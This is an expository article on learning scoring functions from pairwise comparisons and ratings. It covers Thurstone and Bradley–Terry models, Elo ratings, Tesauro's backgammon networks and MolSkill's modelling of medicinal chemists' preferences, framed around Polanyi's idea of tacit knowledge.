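# Learning scoring functions from pairwise preferences and ordinal ratings, and their use for tacit human knowledge

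## Tacit knowledge, comparisons and the score learned from them

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that uses people's judgements about which items are better to learn a function that gives each item a score. The judgements may be choices between two items, grades for single items, or both. Researchers have used the method to build backgammon programs, rank candidate drug molecules and order cases of an eye disease by severity. Developers also use it for part of the training of language models. They learn a score from people's choices between answers, then train the model to produce answers that score highly.

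Preference learning suits people who judge well but struggle to explain their judgements. An experienced examiner can read two essays and say which is better. Asked why, the examiner will mention structure or clarity, but a novice who applied those reasons as rules would still rank many pairs differently. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what an expert can use in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives several examples: a cyclist who keeps upright with no idea how, or with a wrong idea; a medical student who cannot use a textbook list of symptoms until they have practised at the bedside; and an insect taxonomist who needs years to become an expert. In Polanyi's account, the expert relies on many small clues while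 attending to the whole, and a clue loses its meaning once the expert attends to it alone. Some of the clues may be identified later, as when a study of movement shows what a swimmer's muscles do. But a teacher must in the end point to instances and leave the pupil to work out what the teacher cannot explain. In preference learning, an algorithm takes the pupil's place. The expert judges instances, and the algorithm searches for a function that reproduces the judgements.

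### Three kinds of judgement

An examiner can judge essays in three ways. In a pairwise comparison, the examiner says which of two essays is better. In an ordinal rating, the examiner grades a single essay on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. The steps need not be equal, so raising an essay from 4 to 5 may take far more improvement than raising it from 2 to 3. In a graded comparison, the examiner says which of two essays is better and by how much, in ordered steps such as "slightly" and "much".

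Rating an essay takes only one look at that essay, but the resulting number depends on the judge as well as the essay. Each judge has their own cut-points, the scores at which they move from one grade to the next, so a strict examiner's 3 may be a lenient examiner's 4.

Specialists can differ widely in how they use a rating scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, then compared the same paintings in pairs after a two-day break. The experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The three panels saw different paintings, which may explain part of that gap but is unlikely to explain why one expert used the extreme grades for 10% of ratings and another for 81%. The experts differed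 this much even though all of them could consult reference paintings for each grade while they worked.

The same experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. To measure agreement the same way for both methods, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into the comparisons they implied. All five experts on a panel agreed on 28.7% of pairs when the comparisons came from ratings, and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.306 to 0.373, which still leaves plenty of disagreement. The experts always rated the paintings first, and this familiarity may have slightly raised their agreement when comparing. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for image captions. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.7 to 1.0 for ratings, while most raters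 agreed completely when they chose between two captioned images.

The painting experts spent about 108 hours on the comparisons and 7 on the ratings, mainly because each expert had 612 pairs to judge and only 50 paintings to rate.

A single judge's standard also changes over time. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) addresses a known problem in marking examinations, where a rater may grow stricter or more lenient over hours or days of work. The model gives each rater a separate severity for each session and assumes that it is close to the severity in the previous session. The chance of a high grade then depends on the examinee's ability minus the rater's severity at that time. Comparisons help because the severity cancels out. If θ is the quality of an essay and β is the judge's severity that day, a judge who compares two essays in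 one sitting weighs θ₁ − β against θ₂ − β, and the difference is θ₁ − θ₂.

Comparisons and ratings may differ by more than noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a critique of how developers collect human judgements for language models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1971 psychological finding that people may choose A over B yet give B the higher number. They argue that people often build a preference on the spot when a question is unfamiliar or value-laden, and that the form of the question affects the result. They accept that judgements about clear differences in quality probably reflect something more stable.

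### Thurstone's noisy scale

Even practised judges do not always give the same answer when they repeat a comparison. When Zhao and colleagues showed experts the same pairs of paintings twice, the least consistent expert repeated 78.3% of their answers and the most consistent repeated 93.3%. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats this inconsistency as what makes measurement possible.

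Suppose a person looks at a specimen of handwriting many times. On each occasion they perceive some degree of excellence in it, and that degree fluctuates around a most common value. Thurstone spaced out the scale so that the fluctuations form a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and took the centre of the curve as the specimen's score. When the person compares two specimens, they prefer whichever seems better at that moment. If the two centres lie far apart, the same specimen wins nearly every time. If they lie close together, the curves overlap and the answer often flips. The proportion of wins therefore measures the distance between the scores:

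S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scores, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two curves. The term x₁₂ is the proportion of wins converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes about 0.67. The term r is the correlation between the fluctuations in how the two specimens look to the judge, which can move together because of the judge's mood. On a generous day both specimens look better than usual, and the shared change cancels out of the comparison. In the simplest case Thurstone set r to zero, assumed equal spreads and used that spread as the unit of measurement, which gives S₁ − S₂ = √2 x₁₂. A specimen that wins 75% of the time then scores about 0.95 units higher than its rival.

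Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" with an arbitrary zero. The law originally applied to one person judging each pair many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each member judges each pair once, provided that prejudices for or against particular features do not split the group. Much of the later work depends on whether this condition holds.

### The Bradley–Terry model

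Most current work replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one. If s(A) is the score of item A, the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

(Here σ is the logistic function, not one of Thurstone's spreads.) Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in a study of chess; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They note that in practice it usually gives results very similar to those of Thurstone's model. It is attractive partly because it is convenient, since the odds of A over B are e raised to the gap between their scores.

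To find the scores, one starts with a guess and measures how badly it fits. For each comparison the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

The penalty for a choice is 0.11 if the model gave it a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave it 50%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all comparisons as small as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, calls this "logistic regression on reward differences". Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

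Suppose that A beats B in 3 of 4 trials, B beats C in 3 of 4, and nobody has compared A with C. The loss for the first pair is smallest when the model gives A a 75% chance of beating B, which means odds of 3 to 1 and a score gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The gap between B and C is the same, so the gap between A and C is about 2.20. The model therefore predicts that A will beat C with probability σ(2.20) ≈ 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, which is the product of the odds for the other two pairs. Thurstone's simplest case gives 91% for the same data.

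Hamilton and colleagues retell a 1983 argument by Thomas Jech for multiplying odds along a chain of comparisons. Suppose A beats B with probability ¾, B beats C with probability ¾, and A and C are compared only through B. A wins if A beats B and B beats C, which has probability ¾ × ¾ = 9/16. C wins if C beats B and B beats A, which has probability ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. Any other result is left undecided, so A wins nine times as often as C among the decided cases. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues rightly find that "a little bold", since the argument rests on the assumption that comparisons through B are a fair guide to how A compares with C. Real judges may prefer A to B for one reason and B to C for another. Four trials per pair also provide very little evidence. A direct comparison of A with C would test the prediction,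 which matters when the model is wrong.

If A and B are the only items and A wins every comparison, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so the best gap is infinite. With more items, the best scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Practitioners with sparse data usually add a penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite.

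The model determines only the differences between scores. In the example, C, B and A could score 0, 1.10 and 2.20, or 100, 101.10 and 102.20, and every prediction would be the same. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 2.20 does not show that an essay is good, and all three could be bad. If judges compare items only within the same group, each group has its own arbitrary zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves this for answers to different questions, where raising all the scores for one question by the same amount changes no predicted preference. A researcher who needs an absolute standard has to get it from outside the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used a few paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on to place the scores from comparisons on the 1–5 scale.

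### Elo ratings

Chess players know these scores in another form. The Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, is a running estimate that changes after every game, so that nobody has to refit the whole history. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) gives the rule:

new rating = old rating + K(y − p)

Here y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning implied by the old ratings, and K is the step size, commonly 32. With K = 32, a player who beats an equal gains 16 points, while a favourite with a 90% chance gains about 3 points for winning and loses about 29 for losing. On the usual Elo scale, each 400 points of rating gap multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the gap of ln 3 in the example is about 191 points.

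In Elo's update rule, y − p gives the direction in which a player's score must move to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss on the latest game. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) therefore describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method of machine learning, with a fixed step size. Because the step size doesn't shrink, the ratings keep fluctuating, but they can follow a player who improves. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the predicted win rates of players who appear often enough match their actual win rates on average over the long run, as long as the ratings stay bounded. The paper illustrates this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models and each model is treated as a player.

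### Scoring items that nobody has judged

Estimating a separate score for each model is easy in Chatbot Arena, which has few models and many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model on average. But an examiner's essays, or the answers that people judge to train a language model, may each appear in only one comparison. N items then have only N/2 comparisons, while in theory, pinning down separate scores requires a number that grows at least as fast as N log N. Separate scores for old essays also don't help to score a new one.

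A model can instead compute an item's score from its features. Sun and colleagues credit an early version to Springall, who in 1973 made the score a weighted sum of measured features and fitted the weights instead of the scores. Suppose the comparisons lead to a weight of 0.8 for each apt example in an essay and −0.3 for each spelling mistake. An essay with three examples and two mistakes scores 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, and one with a single example and no mistakes scores 0.8. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that an examiner prefers the first essay is 73%, though no examiner has read either. The loss is the same as before. Sparse data can be enough because every comparison helps fit the same few weights.

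A weighted sum of named features suits tacit knowledge poorly, because someone has to name the features. Modern systems instead represent the text, image or molecule as a long list of numbers and train a neural network to turn those numbers into a score, so the expert never has to state which clues matter. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network can recover the underlying score, up to the arbitrary constant, if that score varies smoothly with the numbers and there are enough comparisons. The proof assumes that the numbers contain what the expert responds to. If they omit a quality that influences the expert, the network can at best learn something that tends to accompany that quality, such as length.

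They also point out that picking the best item requires only the right order. Any function that ranks the items in the same order as the true score gives the same winner, even if the gaps between its scores are wrong, so the Bradley–Terry loss is one of several workable choices.

### Reward and value

A learned score can serve as a reward function or a value function. These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function scores a single output or what happens at a single step, while a value function scores a situation, taking into account what is expected to follow from it.

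Suppose two people are driving home, and each loses one point for every minute on the road. The first is in a traffic jam ten minutes from home, and the second is moving freely forty minutes away. Both get a reward of −1 for the next minute, but the value of the first driver's situation is −10 and the second's is −40, so anyone who wants to be home soon would prefer the first. The value of a situation is the reward for the next step plus the value of the situation it is likely to lead to, which for the first driver is −1 plus −9.

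The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula to fit a reward or a value, so which one it learns depends on what the judges took into account. A backgammon expert who prefers one position to another is judging value, because the game gives no reward until it ends and the expert is considering how it will probably end. Someone who picks the better of two finished chatbot answers is usually judging reward. When developers then train another model to achieve a high score, they call the learned scoring function a reward model.

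## Learning to evaluate backgammon positions from an expert's moves

Backgammon is a race in which two players move their pieces round a board according to rolls of two dice, and the first to take all their pieces off wins. A player can hit an opponent's lone piece, which sends it back to the far end of the board, or build a wall of pieces that blocks the opponent's path. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski count more than 400 ways a typical turn can go once the dice are included. That is too many for a program to look far ahead, so it must judge which positions are promising.

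The network learned to judge moves from scores given by Gerald Tesauro, a strong player. He scored moves in 3,202 positions, from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. He could not score every legal move and left most unscored. The training procedure skipped most of the unscored moves and gave the rest random scores between −65 and +35, on the assumption that a move the expert had passed over was more likely to be bad than good. The best network won nearly 60% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems. One version also beat Tesauro by 11 games to 9, but it made serious blunders in nine of the games and was lucky to win five of those.

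### One move, many comparisons

Tesauro's *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988) gives two reasons for not asking an expert to score every move. First, the expert would have the labour of scoring a vast number of obviously bad moves, because a network that never sees bad moves tends to give everything a high score. Second, and more important in Tesauro's view, experts in many fields choose among alternatives rather than think in absolute scores, so scoring is "alien to the expert's way of thinking".

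Tesauro therefore recorded an expert's moves, which required the expert only to play. Each turn shows which positions the player could have reached and which one they chose. His method, comparison training, assumes that the chosen position is better than each of the others. With about 20 legal moves, one recorded choice yields about 19 pairwise comparisons. Tesauro showed the network each pair in both orders, which makes nearly 40 training examples.

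The record does not show how the 19 rejected positions rank against each other, but a small mistake by the player makes few of the comparisons wrong. If the player picks the second-best move, 18 of the 19 comparisons are still correct, whereas picking the tenth-best makes nine of them wrong. Many of the correct comparisons are very easy, since a good player considers only a few candidate moves and never the hopeless ones.

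### The paired network

Tesauro designed his network to rule out two kinds of inconsistency in comparing positions. An ordinary neural network could take two positions as input and learn to output 1 if the first is better and 0 if the second is. But it might rank A above B when A comes first and B above A when B comes first. It might also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which leaves no best move.

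The network has two halves. One receives only position A and reduces it to a single number, s(A), and the other receives only position B and reduces it to s(B). Both halves use the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes, so a position gets the same score from either half. The final unit subtracts s(B) from s(A) and maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. In *Comparison Training for a Rescheduling Problem in Neural Networks*, Keymeulen and de Gerlache use a logistic function for this last step, so the output is the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(s(A) − s(B)). They fit the network by minimising squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss.

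Suppose s(A) is 1.2 and s(B) is 0.5. The output is σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67, so the network ranks A above B. Swapping the positions gives σ(−0.7) ≈ 0.33, which still ranks A above B. The network can't produce a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A, because that would require s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A).

Training uses back-propagation, the standard learning method, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it, keeping the two halves identical. After training, the program needs only one half to score each position it could reach, and it chooses the move that leads to the highest score. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, in *Preference Learning*, credit Tesauro with first formalising this way of learning scores from comparisons, and they consider it elegant because one half can evaluate single positions. They contrast it with methods that learn to compare pairs without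 any underlying scores, which can produce cycles. Finding the ranking that best fits a set of inconsistent comparisons can take an impractical amount of computation.

Tesauro's design cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This matters little in backgammon, because every position has an average result under good play, and those averages cannot form a cycle.

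Each half is a value function for backgammon positions. Tesauro also argued that each half gives an absolute evaluation, which would help with decisions about the doubling cube. A player uses the cube to offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede the game. A sound decision depends on the chance of winning, but Tesauro compared only positions reachable in the same turn, so the zero point of the evaluation is arbitrary.

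A network can choose the best move if it ranks the moves correctly, even when its estimates of their value are inaccurate. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gives an example with two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 picks the wrong move despite being very accurate, while one that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 picks the right move despite much larger errors.

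### What the comparisons achieved

For the 1988 experiment, Tesauro played both sides of 400 games and recorded his preferred move in each position. He left out pure races, where the two sides had already passed each other. He sorted the remaining positions into five types and trained a separate network for each. Four types covered positions where one side is bringing its last pieces home ("bearing in") or taking pieces off ("bearing off"), and the fifth covered everything else. He set aside 200 random positions of each type for testing and trained on about 8,000 others. The first five rows of the table show how often the networks picked his preferred move, and the last two show the share of games won.

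| | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing off | 82% | 83% |
| Bearing in | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bearing off | 56% | 54% |
| Opponent bearing in | 60% | 66% |
| All other positions | 58% | 65% |
| Games won against Gammontool | 59% | 64% |
| Games won against Tesauro | about 35% | about 42% |

The gain from 58% to 65% matters most because the fifth type is the largest and hardest, and it largely determines how well the program plays. The comparison network achieved this gain with about 300 weights, while the score-trained network had 8,000. It had no hidden units, the intermediate units that let a network take account of how its inputs interact, so its score was a weighted sum of 289 numbers describing the board. Tesauro was surprised that adding hidden units did not help, and he could not explain why.

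He also found that the new network blundered less often and in more understandable ways, whereas many of the old network's blunders had seemed random. That impression is subjective, but Tesauro and Sejnowski had described the mistakes of their score-trained networks as falling into clear categories with understandable causes.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of comparisons, because the networks also differed in other ways. The score-trained networks received the position before and after each move, in a coding built around experts' concepts such as "slotting", which means leaving a lone piece on a point the player hopes to secure next turn. The comparison networks received only a simpler description of the final position. They were also trained on every alternative move, rather than three or four per position, and were not given random scores. Tesauro acknowledged that removing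 the random scores may explain some of the improvement in the blunders. But those scores had also helped in the earlier work, where a network trained without them won only 45% of its games against Gammontool.

Tesauro trained both kinds of network on the same 400 games. The records of those games contained only his preferred moves, so the score-trained networks had no expert scores for the moves he rejected. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using recorded choices, and does not show how well a network would do if an expert scored every move.

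The samples are also small. With 200 test positions, chance would typically shift each percentage by about 3.5 points, and the 35% against Tesauro comes from only 100 games. Most of the differences favour comparisons, but their size is uncertain.

### The same method in other hands

A later experiment with Chinese chess is a cleaner test of what a program can learn from experts' moves. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess*, started with a strong program that scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as which pieces remain, where they stand and how freely they can move. Its developers had set the weights by hand. The researchers kept the features and replaced the weights with ones learned from a million positions in expert players' games.

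Whenever the program scores a rejected position above the expert's choice, the learning rule subtracts the rejected position's features from those of the expert's choice and adds the difference to the weights. If the expert's position has more freedom of movement but one pawn fewer, the weight for movement rises and the weight for pawns falls. If several rejected positions score above the expert's choice, the rule uses the average difference. The program with learned weights won 86.58% of its games against the hand-tuned version. People had been able to name things that matter in a position, but the experts' moves were a better guide than hand-tuning to how much each one matters.

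According to Tseng and colleagues, Tesauro also used comparison training to set some of the weights in IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. The shogi program Bonanza used the method and won the 2006 world computer championship, and most top shogi programs then adopted it. Other researchers have since used the paired design to learn chemists' choices between molecules.

Keymeulen and de Gerlache applied the method outside games, at the Belgian airline Sabena, where a team had to choose a substitute whenever a pilot became unavailable. The team wanted to keep the schedule stable and share the work fairly, but its rules were "not well defined". The researchers watched the team for 15 days, described each candidate with 15 numbers, and treated the chosen pilot as better than the other candidates. The network learned the team's choices and could pick the best candidate in new cases similar to old ones,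 although the researchers report no success rate.

Training failed when the data included contradictory decisions. If A beats B on one day and B beats A on another, no pair of scores can satisfy both comparisons. Keymeulen and de Gerlache suggest adding inputs that describe the context, which helps if the team was responding to something the 15 numbers left out. If the team was just inconsistent, the Bradley–Terry model can instead treat the two decisions as evidence that the candidates have similar scores.

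### Learning from results instead of the expert

Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, added hidden units and hand-designed features to networks trained on expert data. It won the backgammon event at the first Computer Olympiad, held in London in 1989, with five wins and no losses. According to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989), it was the first learning program to win a tournament.

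Tesauro then trained a program without an expert's moves. The program, which became TD-Gammon, started from random weights and learned to estimate each side's chance of winning by playing both sides of each game. It used temporal difference learning, in which each estimate serves as a target for the one before. If the network's estimate of White's chance rises from 55% to 60% after the next move, the method adjusts the weights so that the first position would score slightly higher. It also raises the scores of earlier positions in the game, by smaller amounts the further back they are. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate as the target, so the scores are estimates of the chance of winning. Tesauro could later use them in a formula for doubling decisions.

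In his 1992 paper, Tesauro compared this method with comparison training on more than 15,000 of an expert's choices. Both kinds of network received the same plain description of the board, with no hand-designed features. The best self-taught network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, compared with 59.4% for the best expert-trained one. When the two played each other 10,000 times, the self-taught network won 55% of the games. The self-taught network played about as well as Neurogammon, which used hand-designed features. When Tesauro gave a self-taught network those features, it won 71% of its games against Gammontool and was still improving.

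The expert-trained networks were weaker players but were still better at matching the expert's moves in test positions, the main measure in the 1988 experiment. Tesauro pointed out that a network can score higher on this measure by copying the expert's mistakes and arbitrary habits.

He also suggested that imitation fell short because the expert liked to build walls, and the networks that copied this style often reached complicated positions that they could not evaluate properly. The self-taught networks tended toward running and tactical fights, and they had trained on the situations that their own style produced. The largest self-taught network also trained on 200,000 games, far more than any expert could record, so the result does not show that a network learns more from one game's outcome than from one expert choice.

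The experts were also wrong about some opening moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that for about 30 years nearly all of them slotted after an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured separating the two rearmost pieces instead. A few leading players tried this and won tournaments, and slotting on these rolls virtually disappeared from competition. A network that perfectly imitated the experts of the 1980s would have kept making the inferior move. By 1995, a later version of TD-Gammon with hand-designed features and a short search ahead had lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

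Game results can also supply the comparisons. *DeepChess* (2017) describes a chess program that learned from pairs of positions, one from a game that White won and one from a game that White lost, so no expert had to choose between them. But such a program needs definite results and a great many games. The Sabena schedulers' work produced no final score, and their choices were the only record of what made a good substitute.

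## Learning which molecules medicinal chemists prefer

Medicinal chemists decide which molecules a drug company should make and test. The results of their choices take years to arrive and are hard to interpret. Lowe (2015), a medicinal chemist, notes that chemists often reject a molecule because a project with a similar one failed, though they may not know whether the molecule or the biological target was at fault. Chemists still develop a strong sense of which molecules look promising. To capture that sense, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, asked chemists at the drug company Novartis to choose between pairs of molecules, then trained a model on the choices to score molecules. They named the software MolSkill.

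### How well chemists agree

Earlier studies gave reason to doubt that medicinal chemists had shared preferences to learn. Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram (2004), in *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*, tested thirteen chemists while the company Pharmacia was deciding which compounds to acquire. The chemists went through lists of about 2,000 compounds and struck out any they considered undesirable. The researchers had secretly added the same 250 compounds to every list, which a very experienced colleague had already rejected. The chemists were not very consistent in which compounds they rejected. Lowe describes a study in which chemists received the same lists again after some months. None seemed to notice, and a chemist's two sets of picks differed about as much as the picks of two different chemists.

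In *Development of a Method for Evaluating Drug-Likeness and Ease of Synthesis* (2003), Takaoka, Endo and colleagues had five chemists grade 3,980 compounds for ease of synthesis and for drug-likeness, meaning how suitable a molecule looks as a drug. The correlation between two chemists' grades ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 for drug-likeness and from 0.40 to 0.56 for ease of synthesis, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One chemist gave the top grade for drug-likeness to only four compounds. The grades were too inconsistent for a model that ranks compounds, so the researchers trained a filter to recognise the kind of compound that all five chemists had placed in the bottom two of the four grades. Such compounds made up 39% of the total.

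Averaging over many chemists works better. In *Modeling a Crowdsourced Definition of Molecular Complexity*, Sheridan, Zorn and colleagues (2014) had 386 chemists at Merck rate the complexity of 2,681 molecules from 1 to 5. The chemists did not agree strongly with one another, but a model with a handful of measurable features accounted for about 88% of the variation in the average ratings. The drawback is that each molecule needs many ratings.

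In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. They asked 19 chemists to pick promising starting points from about 4,000 fragments, which are small molecules that chemists build up into drugs. They trained models to predict each chemist's picks from measurable properties. Most chemists relied on only one or two kinds of property, such as size, polarity or the arrangement of rings. They often relied on the same properties but wanted different values. For example, one chemist favoured fragments with one or two separate rings and another avoided them.

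The chemists' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. The chemists overestimated how many properties they used and often didn't realize that molecular size mattered to them. Like the experts Polanyi described, they knew more than they could tell, but the rule they followed was often simpler than their explanation of it.

Choung and colleagues cite this study, along with the one at Pharmacia, as evidence that chemists are only weakly consistent in their own judgments and agree only weakly with each other. But Kutchukian and colleagues found that their models predicted most chemists' choices on fragments held back from training, and concluded that most chemists' judgments are internally consistent. If so, a model could learn one chemist's preferences fairly well, but a single score for all chemists would be harder to justify.

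### A deliberately vague question

Choung and colleagues asked for pairwise comparisons because they suspected that ratings suffer from anchoring, in which a judge starts from a reference value and adjusts it too little or too much. The 35 participants worked in medicinal, organic, analytical or computational chemistry and varied in seniority. They made more than 5,000 choices over several months.

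The chemists were asked to imagine the early stage of a virtual screening campaign, in which researchers search a large collection of molecules by computer for ones worth testing. Each time, the chemists saw two molecules and chose which to follow up. Choung and colleagues included simple requirements in the question, such as that the drug should work when swallowed, but no particular disease or laboratory data. They kept it vague so that the chemists would answer quickly, on gut feeling, so one chemist might be thinking of toxicity and another of how hard the molecule would be to make.

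The molecules came from ChEMBL, a public database. In two pilot rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, everyone judged the same 200 pairs and then 20 of them again, in a different order and position on the screen. After the first round, some chemists complained of having to choose between "plague" and "cholera" when both molecules contained an obviously toxic part. The researchers removed such molecules with Novartis's existing written filters, which left about 1.8 million.

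| Kappa | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Between chemists | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Chemists with their own earlier answers | 0.60 | 0.59 |

When two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.40 means that two chemists agree on about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement between chemists may have fallen in the second round because the filters removed the molecules that were easiest to reject. Chemists also varied widely in how consistent they were with their own earlier answers. One gave the same answer to every repeated pair in both rounds, while another had a kappa of only 0.16 in the second round, although 20 repeated pairs is a small sample.

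Choung and colleagues report higher agreement than in previous studies and partly credit the use of comparisons. It is hard to judge whether comparisons helped, because the earlier studies also used different molecules, questions and measures of agreement. A cleaner test would have the same chemists both rate and compare the same molecules, as Zhao and colleagues did with paintings.

In the main study, each pair went to only one chemist. This let the researchers cover far more molecules in the time the chemists had, but it meant treating all 35 chemists as a single judge. Thurstone allowed this for groups that are not divided by prejudice, but Kutchukian and colleagues found chemists with opposite tastes, which is that kind of division. If half the chemists like a ring system and half dislike it, the model learns that the ring system makes no difference, even though it matters to every chemist.

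### From choices to a score for any molecule

MolSkill describes each molecule with a fingerprint of 2,048 counts, which record how often various small arrangements of atoms occur in it, and a list of standard calculated properties, such as weight and polarity. A neural network turns these numbers into a score. It has the same paired design as Tesauro's backgammon network and learns by reducing the Bradley–Terry loss. Once trained, the network can score molecules that no chemist has seen.

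The comparisons leave the zero point open, so Choung and colleagues added a penalty:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (sum of squared scores)

Suppose two molecules score 4 and 6. Changing the scores to −1 and 1 keeps the gap at 2, so the predicted preference stays the same, but the sum of squares falls from 52 to 2. The penalty therefore pulls the scores towards a centre of zero. Choung and colleagues set λ to about one millionth, which was enough to centre the scores. A score of zero then means roughly the middle of the training molecules.

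In MolSkill's published scores, and in those below, lower is better. The paper's figures and examples follow this convention, but its printed formula gives the preferred molecule the higher score. Chemists would probably reject a molecule that scores 9. The choice of sign is arbitrary, but a user who gets it wrong would select the worst molecules in a collection.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

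With 1.8 million molecules, there are more than a trillion possible pairs. To make good use of about 5,000 answers, Choung and colleagues used active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training examples. They collected the answers in batches of 1,000. After each batch, they retrained the network, drew a large random sample of new pairs and picked the ones it was most uncertain about.

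They measured uncertainty by running the network 100 times on each pair, randomly switching off a fifth of its units each time. If three runs predict gaps of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 between the two molecules' scores, uncertainty is low, whereas gaps of −2, 0.5 and 3 mean that the network has learned little relevant to the pair and a chemist's answer would be informative.

This differs from choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted gap. If the gap is near zero on every run, the model predicts with high confidence that the two molecules are about equally attractive. The chemist's answer is then close to a coin toss, so training on it improves the model little.

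Without a constraint, such a method can repeatedly select molecules of the same unfamiliar kind. The researchers therefore grouped similar molecules into clusters and allowed at most one comparison between any two clusters in each batch.

### How well the score predicts choices

Choung and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well their model predicted chemists' choices. AUROC is the chance that the model gives "left" a higher probability for a pair in which the chemist chose the left molecule than for a pair in which the chemist chose the right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

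On pairs held back from training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000 and was still rising when the study ended, which Choung and colleagues take as a sign that more data would help. On the pilot pairs, also never used for training, it rose over the first three batches and then stayed at about 0.75. The researchers suggest it levelled off because the pilots contained so few pairs. But the pilot pairs stayed the same throughout, while each new batch changed the mix of held-back pairs, so the pilots may be the better guide to whether more data would help.

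Disagreement among chemists also limits how well any single score can predict their choices. Suppose that, in every pair, 80% of chemists prefer the same molecule. Two chemists then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.36, midway between the values from the two pilots. A perfect model of the majority's taste would have an AUROC of 0.80 when predicting individual chemists' answers. The limit could be slightly higher if agreement varied from pair to pair. By this rough estimate, MolSkill is much closer to the best possible result for a single score than to guessing, and further gains would have to come mostly from learning how individual chemists differ.

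### Whether the score adds to existing measures

Chemists already have many formulas for judging molecules. One of the best known is QED, which combines several simple properties into a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1. Asking chemists 5,000 questions would have been of little use if MolSkill had only reproduced QED, so Choung and colleagues compared its scores with a long list of standard properties. No correlation was stronger than 0.4, and the strongest was with QED. They concluded that MolSkill's scores provide information about molecules that existing software does not.

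A score can correlate weakly with each of several properties even when together they determine it completely. For example, if a score is the sum of ten unrelated properties with the same spread, its correlation with each is only 0.32. MolSkill calculates its score partly from standard properties and could be combining them in a similar way, so its weak correlations with single properties are not strong evidence that it captures something else. The researchers had also excluded molecules with very high or very low QED, and narrowing the range of a measure usually weakens its correlations. A stronger test would be to fit a simple formula with all the properties at once and see how much worse it predicts the chemists' choices than MolSkill does.

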